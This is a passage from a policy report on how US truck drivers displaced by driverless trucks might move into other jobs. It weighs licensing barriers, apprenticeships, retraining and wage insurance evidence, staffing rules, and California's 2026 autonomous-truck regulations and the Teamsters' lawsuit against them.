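| Railway workers | High school diploma | 1 to 12 months | $37.90 | +34% | +153% |

The hourly comparison probably overstates long-haul truckers' pay, because the survey's hourly figures are based on a 40-hour week. At 60 hours a week for 50 weeks, truckers' median annual pay of $58,640 comes to about $19.55 an hour, slightly less than a nursing assistant earns. The survey also leaves out overtime pay, which is common among electricians, so many earn more in a year than their hourly rate suggests.

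Delivery driving is the easiest of the driving jobs to enter. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Delivery Truck Drivers and Driver/Sales Workers*, training takes a month or less and some employers hire people without a high school diploma. The requirement for a clean driving record could still exclude some applicants, and teenage restaurant workers may not have a driving licence.

Railways pay the most and require little education. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Railroad Workers* lists a high school diploma and a moderate period of on-the-job training, which the bureau defines as between one month and a year. But the bureau expects only 600 more railway jobs between 2025 and 2035, so dropping the diploma requirement would hardly help displaced truckers.

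Crane work is hard to enter directly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Material Moving Machine Operators* says that crane operators typically need experience in a related occupation, so a trucker might have to operate other construction machines first. The country also had only about 43,000 crane operators in May 2025.

Diesel repair had 316,000 jobs in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Diesel Service Technicians and Mechanics*. Truckers already inspect their vehicles and do basic maintenance, which should help them enter the trade, but new mechanics typically need more than a year of on-the-job training.

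### What a commercial driver's licence is worth outside trucking

Bus driving makes the most direct use of a trucker's commercial driver's licence (CDL). According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Bus Drivers*, all bus drivers need a passenger endorsement on the licence, and school bus drivers need a second endorsement. Each endorsement requires another knowledge test and driving test. A trucker may then get a shorter training period than someone new to large vehicles.

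Transit and intercity bus drivers earn about as much as truckers. Local governments employ 54% of the bus drivers and paid them a median of $63,140 in May 2024, compared with $57,440 for heavy-truck drivers. Charter bus companies paid $46,680, and their drivers may be away from home for long periods, as long-haul truckers are.

About 71% of bus drivers work on school buses. Their hourly pay is reasonable, but they work only when schools are open. A driver who works 25 hours a week for 36 weeks at the median rate makes about $20,700 a year. That could suit a 63-year-old trucker who wants some income before retiring, but it won't support a family.

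The licence is also useful in construction, where operators often need a CDL to haul their machines between sites, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Construction Equipment Operators*. Many beginners learn on light equipment, such as a trench roller, and later move on to bulldozers. A few states require a special licence for bulldozers, loaders and backhoes. Some states and cities require pile-driver operators to have a crane licence, which is another obstacle to the pile-driving jobs that truckers often clicked on in Indeed's data. The United States had only about 3,200 of those jobs in 2024.

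The bureau expects 81,800 openings a year for bus drivers and 46,200 for construction equipment operators. If bus openings are divided the same way as bus jobs, about 24,000 are in transit and intercity work. Jobs that use a CDL and pay about as much as trucking would therefore have roughly 70,000 openings a year. That is more than six times the 11,000 layoffs in the worst year of Waschik and colleagues' model, but other people will want those jobs too.

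A CDL gives truckers little protection from that competition. Viscelli reported that far more Americans hold one than there are trucks that require it. Some bus companies also let new employees earn the licence during training, so bus driving is a realistic option for ride-hailing drivers, and a laid-off trucker may have only a slight advantage over them. Ride-hailing drivers could earn much more on a city bus than in a shuttle van, where median pay is $17.93 an hour.

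A truck driver whose commercial driver's licence (CDL) is suspended, which can happen after a drink-driving conviction, also can't move into bus driving or construction jobs that involve hauling equipment. Other states can refuse to license the driver while the CDL is suspended.

#### Health, age and background checks

Interstate bus drivers must pass a physical exam every two years, and most states have similar rules for other bus drivers. They need at least 20/40 vision and must be able to hear a forced whisper from five feet away. A condition such as epilepsy or high blood pressure can disqualify them if it might make their driving unsafe. Interstate truckers already take a similar exam, so the requirement is mainly a new obstacle for taxi drivers and restaurant workers, though it also prevents truckers who can no longer pass the exam from switching to buses.

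Many states require bus drivers to be at least 18, or 21 if they cross state lines, which excludes many of the teenagers who work in restaurants. Most bus drivers must also pass a background check. Nursing assistants in some states must too, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nursing Assistants and Orderlies*. People with criminal records who could get kitchen work may therefore be unable to get some of the most plentiful alternative jobs.

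Older truckers may also find the work too physically demanding. Construction equipment operators may have to lift more than 50 pounds, and electricians carry components that weigh up to 50 pounds. Nursing assistants lift and move patients, and they have one of the highest rates of injury and illness of any occupation. Transit and intercity bus drivers also have one of the highest rates, mostly because of vehicle accidents. Skill-similarity scores don't show whether an older trucker with a bad back could do these jobs.

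### Whether an apprenticeship is worth it

Most electricians train through a four- or five-year apprenticeship, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Electricians*. Each year typically includes 2,000 hours of paid work plus some technical instruction. Most states then require a test and a licence. The bureau expects 75,900 more electrician jobs between 2025 and 2035, partly because AI data centres are increasing demand for electricity.

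Because apprentices are paid, the main cost for many of them is the income they could have earned elsewhere. Suppose an apprentice starts on $42,640, about the median full-time pay of an electrician's helper, and their pay rises evenly to electricians' median of $63,190 in year five:

| Year | Apprentice's pay | Compared with trucking ($58,640) | Compared with delivery driving ($44,870) |
|---|---|---|---|
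| 1 | $42,640 | −$16,000 | −$2,230 |
| 2 | $47,780 | −$10,860 | +$2,910 |
| 3 | $52,920 | −$5,720 | +$8,050 |
| 4 | $58,050 | −$590 | +$13,180 |
| 5 (qualified) | $63,190 | +$4,550 | +$18,320 |

A trucker who becomes an apprentice electrician loses about $33,000 over four years compared with staying in trucking, and then needs more than seven years to make it up. Someone who started at 35 would break even at about 46, and someone who started at 55 at about 66. On these figures, a trucker in their fifties would be unwise to leave a secure job for an apprenticeship.

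But a laid-off trucker may not be able to earn $58,640 again. If the realistic alternative is delivery driving, the apprentice is ahead by the end of the second year, and the training could pay off even for someone aged 55. The first year would be difficult, because a household that had relied on a trucker's income would have $16,000 less.

The choice is much easier for a fast-food worker, who would earn about $11,400 more in the first year of this apprenticeship than even a full-time year at $15.00 an hour would bring ($31,200). Their problem is getting a place. The bureau expects 72,700 openings for electricians a year, but unions, contractors and their associations run the programmes, and young restaurant workers would compete with applicants who already have construction experience. Applicants also need a high school diploma or equivalent, which rules out some kitchen staff and truckers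 until they get one.

### How much formal requirements deter drivers

Bratanova and colleagues found that Australian truckers moved into occupations with higher formal requirements than trucking half as often as into those without, and that higher pay did little to offset this. By their equation, an occupation with higher requirements would have to pay about AU$78,000 a year more than an otherwise similar one to attract as many truckers. That is more than the median full-time pay for truck driving. The figure shouldn't be taken literally, because it is based on very different occupations and the pay estimate is uncertain. But it suggests that a good salary won't bring many truckers into a job if they have to qualify for it first.

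The study records only whether an occupation's official skill level is higher than trucking's and does not measure licensing separately. It therefore treats a job that needs a trade certificate the same as one that needs a medical degree. Some drivers may also have avoided jobs that require more qualifications for other reasons, such as not wanting to work in an office.

Formal qualifications are a smaller obstacle to moving into the most similar jobs. Of the 17 Australian occupations closest to truck driving, only train and tram driving requires a higher qualification. Bratanova and colleagues rated the qualification gap as non-existent for delivery and forklift driving, minimal for driving buses and operating earthmoving machines, and moderate for operating cranes. Location, pay and the number of vacancies are therefore more likely than qualifications to limit moves into most of these jobs.

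### Why few truckers enter care work

Formal requirements don't explain why so few truckers go into care. Nursing assistants often have to complete a course with supervised clinical work and pass an exam, and those in nursing homes must be on a state register. Federal rules require at least 75 hours of training for nursing-home aides, much less than the three to six months a trucker typically spends at driving school, although some states require more. Orderlies, who move patients and clean treatment areas, need no licence.

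Pay is a deterrent, but it can't be the whole explanation either, because freight handling pays slightly less than nursing assistance and was still a common destination among for-hire truckers who changed occupation.

Truckers know freight work and the people who do it, so familiarity is probably part of the reason. Many men may also be reluctant to bathe and dress patients, or employers may prefer to hire women. Burks and Monaco studied only men, so their data can't separate these explanations. Restaurant workers, more than half of whom are women, moved into care more often, but the figures for them include people who went to cook or clean in care homes.

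Care work could appeal more to displaced workers if they considered the jobs it can lead to as well as the first one. Licensed practical nurses provide basic medical care and need a certificate but not a degree. Their median annual pay was $64,400 in May 2025, about 10% more than that of heavy-truck drivers. A waiter who started as a nursing assistant and later qualified as a practical nurse would almost double their hourly pay, from $16.94 to $30.96. A trucker taking the same route would first have to accept a 28% cut in hourly pay, and would have fewer working years to make up the loss.

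### What the requirements protect

Many of these rules exist for good reasons. Faulty wiring can kill the electrician or the building's residents, and a nursing assistant may be alone with a patient who can't complain about poor treatment. A bus driver who has a seizure puts dozens of passengers at risk. Removing these rules would help some displaced workers get jobs but could harm others.

Entry requirements can also help keep pay high enough to make a job worth training for. Port trucking pays badly partly because it is easy to enter. If electrical work became as easy to enter, more truckers and cooks could do it, but the wage would probably fall.

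Giving people credit for what they already know carries less risk. Electrical apprenticeships can be shorter for people with relevant experience from construction or the military, and bus companies can shorten training for CDL holders without dropping the passenger tests. A diesel repair programme could let an experienced trucker skip the lessons on basic vehicle inspection, which would save some time, though the trucker would still have to learn to rebuild an engine.

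## Whether retraining, wage insurance and staffing rules change the outcome

Courses and licences only help people who are willing to pursue them, and most truck drivers don't seem to plan to. Shoag, Strain and Veuger (2021), in *How Do Workers Perceive the Risks from Automation*, asked US truckers how they would respond if they had to leave the occupation within a year. 22% mentioned going back to school, 28% said they would save money, and 32% said they would do nothing to prepare.

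Wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who take a lower-paid job, has stronger evidence than most retraining. It gets people back to work sooner but doesn't seem to change which jobs they take. Rules requiring a human in the truck would save far more driving jobs but would cost much more.

### What truckers expect

Recruiters for Shoag and colleagues approached 1,237 long-haul drivers at truck stops in Oklahoma, Louisiana and Texas. Only 123 of them, about a tenth, answered the main survey, so the results are a rough guide to what truckers think. The average respondent was 45 and had driven trucks for 16 years.

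Among respondents, 56% expected driverless vehicles to dominate the roads within 50 years, and 44% were very or somewhat worried about them. About a quarter expected a lot fewer trucking jobs within ten years.

Drivers also thought retraining was expensive. Half believed one community college course would cost more than $600, and almost a third said $1,000 or more. Shoag and colleagues put the true average close to zero, because financial aid covers the typical student's tuition. The drivers' estimates may have been closer to what they would pay themselves, since they earned about $68,000 on average and might get less aid than a typical student.

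The most worried drivers were often the ones investing in trucking, by seeking endorsements that would let them haul other kinds of freight. Shoag and colleagues' regression results imply these shares of drivers seeking an endorsement:

| | Thinks a course costs $600 or more | Thinks a course costs less |
|---|---|---|
| Very concerned about automation | 42% | 12% |
| Less concerned | 11% | 20% |

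Shoag and colleagues see this as a wasteful race for the remaining jobs that better information about college costs might prevent. But they didn't test the effect of telling drivers the true price. They compared drivers who already had different beliefs about it, and only about 36 of the 123 counted as very concerned. Drivers who had already decided to study may have then looked up the price, which would produce the same pattern even if the price had no effect on their decision.

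An extra endorsement can also make sense for an individual driver. California's new rules, for example, don't let driverless trucks carry hazardous materials or bulk liquids, so a driver qualified to haul them may keep working longer.

Shoag and colleagues' own calculations suggest that knowing the price wouldn't be enough for many drivers. They estimated future earnings, in today's money, for a trucker, for someone in other work with a high school diploma, and for someone with some college education or an associate's degree. A driver who stays in trucking and spends $5,000 on endorsements can expect:

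Value of staying = p × trucking earnings + (1 − p) × other high-school earnings − $5,000

For a 35-year-old, the three earnings figures are $718,700, $461,700 and $580,800. Even if college is free, it becomes the better choice only when the chance of keeping a trucking job falls below about 48%. For a 55-year-old, the figures are $509,000, $301,500 and $363,300, and the chance has to fall below about 32%.

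By this calculation, which assumes that truckers' pay keeps growing, it is reasonable for a driver to wait until layoffs are close. If pay stops growing, younger drivers do better by going to college, but older ones still don't.

### What retraining achieves

US training programmes in general have had limited success in moving people into new occupations. A 2018 review of evaluations by Card, Kluve and Weber, which Shoag and colleagues cite, found that they also tend to do less for older workers, a group that includes many truckers.

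Community college looks better, as one review of 17 studies found that it raised earnings by 13% to 21%, or $4,500 to $7,150 a year. Some of the research followed displaced workers. Technical subjects raised earnings most. A trucker who moves into delivery driving loses about $13,800 a year at median pay, so a gain of that size would make up between a third and a half of the loss. However, people who choose college may be more motivated than those who don't, and these studies can't fully adjust for that difference.

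#### Trade Adjustment Assistance

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) was a federal programme for people who lost their jobs because of foreign competition. It paid for retraining and extended their unemployment benefits for up to three years, as long as they stayed in training. Government investigators decided which layoffs qualified, and some were more lenient than others.

*Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2018) uses that leniency as a natural experiment. If two similar factories close and only one gets a lenient investigator, luck largely decides which workers receive help. Comparing such cases over 20 years, Hyman found that approved workers earned about $50,000 more over the following decade, because more of them worked and their pay was higher. The annual gain shrank and was gone by the tenth year.

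That is one of the most encouraging results for retraining displaced workers. A 55-year-old trucker would be near retirement by the time the benefit faded. But TAA combined training with long unemployment benefits, so a short course without the income support might achieve much less. Between 2009 and 2022 the programme spent $9.2 billion on 341,311 people, or about $27,000 each. At that price, helping all 11,000 drivers laid off in the worst year in Waschik and colleagues' model would cost about $300 million.

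#### Training for particular employers

Sectoral programmes train people for jobs that employers in one industry need to fill, such as IT support or healthcare. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2022) reviewed randomised trials of programmes for low-wage workers and found that they raised earnings by about a tenth to a third. Participants gained mainly by moving into better-paid occupations, which general training often fails to help people do.

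These participants resemble restaurant staff more than truckers. A 20% gain on a full-time counter wage of $31,200 would add about $6,200 a year. A trucker who had been earning $58,640 could complete the same programme and still take a pay cut.

The programmes also screen applicants. A cook with little English or no high school diploma might not get in, so the results don't show what would happen if a city offered places to all its laid-off restaurant workers.

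### How wage insurance works

Wage insurance pays part of the difference when a displaced worker's new job pays less than the old one. The version in TAA covered half:

Income in the new job = new pay + 0.5 × (old pay − new pay)

Under the wage insurance program, someone who had earned $50,000 and took a job paying $40,000 would get another $5,000 a year. Payments lasted up to two years and could not exceed $10,000 in total. Recipients had to be at least 50, and the new job could not pay more than $50,000.

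At the median wages in the previous section, a displaced worker who met the age rule and worked full time would have received:

| Move | Old pay | New pay | Top-up over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy trucking to delivery driving | $58,640 | $44,870 | $10,000 (the maximum) |
| Heavy trucking to warehouse labour | $58,640 | $40,250 | $10,000 (the maximum) |
| Heavy trucking to transit bus driving | $58,640 | $59,050 | None |
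| Fast-food counter work to care work | $31,200 | $35,800 | None |

The new delivery driver would lose about $27,500 in pay over the two years and get a little over a third of it back.

#### What happened to the people who could claim it

Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, studied 76,500 people from about 1,000 firms that had applied for TAA. They compared workers just over 50, who could claim wage insurance, with workers just under 50, who could not. Disability insurance also becomes easier to get at 50, which leads some people to stop working. To remove that effect, the researchers measured the same age gap among workers whose firms had been refused TAA:

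Effect of wage insurance = gap at age 50 in approved firms − gap at age 50 in refused firms

Eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years. Their earnings over four years, not counting the top-ups, were 26% higher, a gain of more than $18,000. The effect on employment had faded to zero by the end of the fourth year. Hyman and colleagues estimated that the government recovered more in taxes and unused unemployment benefits than it paid out.

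The size of the gain depends a good deal on the adjustment for disability insurance. A chart in the NBER summary shows that, within approved firms alone, workers over 50 earned only about $10,000 more than those under 50.

The younger workers could get training and long unemployment benefits instead of wage insurance, so some of them were presumably in class while the older workers were taking jobs. This could have affected the comparison, but Hyman and colleagues simulated less generous benefits and concluded that it didn't drive their results. However, *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of Virginia, suggested that wage insurance and TAA training may have similar effects in the long run.

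Workers eligible for wage insurance earned more than the others, mainly because they spent about four months less out of work. They were no more likely to change industry or move, although supporters had hoped the insurance would encourage people to leave declining industries for growing ones. Their new jobs were no better or worse. A laid-off trucker with wage insurance would therefore probably end up in the same kind of job as one without it, but sooner and with a smaller initial loss.

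#### Who it would suit

Truckers in their fifties who work for an employer are fairly similar to the people in the study. TAA covered many industries, and the effects didn't differ noticeably by education, sex, race or local unemployment. The results are less informative about a 25-year-old cook, because the people studied lost their jobs at around 50.

Counter staff would rarely qualify for a payment under this formula, because they mostly lose hours and weeks of work rather than hourly pay. Ride-hailing drivers and owner-operators have no employer whose layoffs an investigator could certify, and no simple record of their old wage.

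The rules of a wage insurance scheme affect how many people use it. Canada tested a more generous version that covered 75% of the gap between old and new wages, but participants had to find full-time work within 26 weeks, and the effects were modest. In the US study, more than 40% of the eligible workers who found a job took longer than 26 weeks. Germany required people to apply before starting the new job, and few did.

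Nobody has tried wage insurance on a large scale. Fewer than 0.3% of people filing new unemployment claims in the United States were eligible for it. If thousands of truckers in one region used it to take warehouse jobs quickly, some would get jobs that would otherwise have gone to other applicants.

Displaced drivers can't currently claim Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), because the US Department of Labor stopped accepting new petitions on 1 July 2022. The US House of Representatives' *TAA Modernization Act* (2026), a bill drafted in March 2026, would revive the programme. But even when TAA was open, a driver whose employer bought driverless trucks would not normally have qualified, because it was for job losses linked to trade.

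### Keeping a human on board

Staffing rules are instead meant to reduce the number of drivers who need a new job. A law could require a human operator in every heavy truck, even one that drives itself. Four in five California voters support such a law, according to a poll cited by Teamsters California (2026), the state branch of the truckers' union.

The union cites safety as well as jobs. A loaded truck can weigh 80,000 pounds and travels at highway speed, so a software failure could do far more damage than in a robotaxi. An operator could also deal with breakdowns and secure a shifting load.

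The main cost of requiring a human operator on board is the operator's wage. If the rule preserved all of the roughly 528,500 long-haul jobs in the federal estimate at truckers' median pay, freight customers would keep paying about $31 billion a year for them. Some of that money would go to drivers who would otherwise have retired or found good jobs elsewhere. Wage insurance, by comparison, costs at most $10,000 per person in total. The operator may also need rest breaks, which would remove much of the benefit of a truck that can run all night.

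The rule might not protect pay either. If the software does the driving, companies might argue that the operator needs less skill and should earn less.

If driverless trucks prove safer than human drivers, a staffing rule that makes them uneconomic would also lead to avoidable deaths. About 40,000 Americans die in vehicle collisions each year. Driverless trucks have not yet driven enough miles to show whether they are safer.

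Limiting the speed of adoption would cost much less than a permanent staffing requirement. Regulators could, for example, allow driverless trucks on a few more routes each year. If that kept the number of jobs cut below the number of drivers who normally leave, most companies could avoid layoffs, though they would still hire fewer new drivers.

#### California's rules and the lawsuit against them

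Until 2026, California was the only state that prohibited large self-driving vehicles. *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) attributes the ban partly to unions' objections about lost jobs. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) lifted the ban on 28 April 2026. The DMV's announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), stressed stricter safety oversight and the opening of the state's freight market.

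The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes new rules that let companies remove the driver in stages. A company must test its heavy trucks for 500,000 miles with a driver on board, then for another 500,000 miles without one, before it can deploy them. Only 100,000 miles of each stage have to be in California.

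This won't delay a well-funded company for long, because ten trucks that each cover 500 miles a day would complete a stage in 100 days. The limits on roads and cargo may protect more jobs. Driverless trucks can't carry oversized loads or move household goods, and they mostly have to avoid roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, except on direct routes between sites such as depots and warehouses. Those limits leave much local delivery work to human drivers.

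Teamsters California sued on 5 August 2026, asking a court to throw out the rules. Its argument is mostly about procedure. California agencies must study the economic effects of any major regulation, but the DMV used a shorter process meant for rules with less than $50 million in first-year costs or benefits. Riquelmy reports in *Union sues California over plans to fast-track autonomous trucks* that the department estimated the cost at $5.8 million, while the union put direct costs at almost $288 million. The union also objected to the department's claim that the rules would eliminate no jobs.

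Both sides' figures should be treated with caution. The union's estimate includes what companies would spend on trucks, buildings, test drivers and technicians, and some of that spending would create jobs. The union also warns that more than 200,000 California drivers could eventually lose their jobs, but that number includes local drivers as well as long-haul ones. If 29% of them do long-haul work, which is the highest national estimate, about 58,000 jobs are at risk in the nearer term. The department's forecast of no job losses could be right for the first year, when trucks are still being tested with drivers, but it is hard to believe after that.

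California's first permits for self-driving trucks went to Aurora and Kodiak days after the Teamsters sued, and they still require a safety driver behind the wheel (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are on the road*). Kodiak's chief executive called the regulations "a major unlock for freight innovation" (Lockridge, 2026, *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*). *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they're suing to stop it* (2026), an opinion piece from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, accuses the union of obstructing the technology instead of adapting to it, as it did when trucks replaced horses.

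A win for the union would probably delay the job losses rather than prevent them, because the department could carry out the economic study and issue similar rules again. A political decision could last longer, and Xavier Becerra promised during the 2026 campaign for governor to reverse the heavy-truck rules if elected. Even a lasting ban would apply only in California, so companies could still run driverless trucks as far as the state line and have human drivers take over there.

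### Negotiated guarantees

A union can also let the employer automate in return for a guarantee that protects current workers, as the Pacific coast dockworkers did. The employer then avoids paying permanently for an operator it doesn't need, because the guarantee ends when the last covered worker retires.

Employers could afford some protection for drivers if the technology works as planned. If a driverless truck costs an extra $100,000, as Waschik and colleagues initially assumed, and saves one driver's median pay, the savings cover the extra cost in about 1.7 years. Giving the driver a year's pay as severance would extend that to 2.7 years, well within the truck's nine-year life. This calculation excludes remote staff and software fees, and the savings from running the truck for longer hours.

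Critics point out that such deals may raise prices for customers and that they favour insiders. A guarantee for long-serving linehaul drivers would not help the non-union truckload drivers whose jobs are likely to go first. A carrier that has promised lifetime jobs could also lose business to a new company that never employed drivers.

### The jobs that driverless-truck companies offer

Companies developing driverless trucks say they will need former drivers. Torc's *Potential Workforce Impacts of Autonomous Trucks*, an industry advocacy leaflet, lists new roles such as hub operator, remote assistant, fleet manager, technician and inspector. It gives no numbers, wages or locations for these jobs.

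The leaflet does show that the companies value trucking experience. It quotes six employees, including people who had driven for 17, 20, 30 and 40 years and now work for companies such as Aurora and Gatik. Several say the technology will let truckers work closer to home. It quotes no one who was unhappy with the change, or who applied and didn't get a job.

Two of the six are safety drivers, who ride in the truck during testing meant to make them unnecessary. This may not provide much work. California requires 500,000 miles of testing with a driver, which at an average of 50 miles per hour takes 10,000 hours, or one year's work for five full-time drivers. Companies will test more than the minimum, on new routes and with new software.

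Remote assistance jobs could last longer, since driverless trucks will still encounter situations they can't handle. Former truckers would be good at this work. But California accepts foreign driving licences for remote staff, so companies can hire in countries with lower wages. As with robotaxi depots, there will also be far fewer support jobs than lost driving jobs.

Technicians and inspectors have to be where the trucks are, which makes their jobs harder to move abroad. But they will mostly work near the hubs, and a driver in a small town may live hours from the nearest one. Repairing sensors and computers also takes skills that few truckers have, so many of these jobs could go to people who already work as mechanics or electronics technicians.

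The leaflet also claims, more broadly, that trucking will need more drivers each year even as automation spreads. It cites official projections of over 240,000 openings a year, but nearly all of those openings are to replace people who leave, and companies can keep hiring while employing fewer drivers overall.
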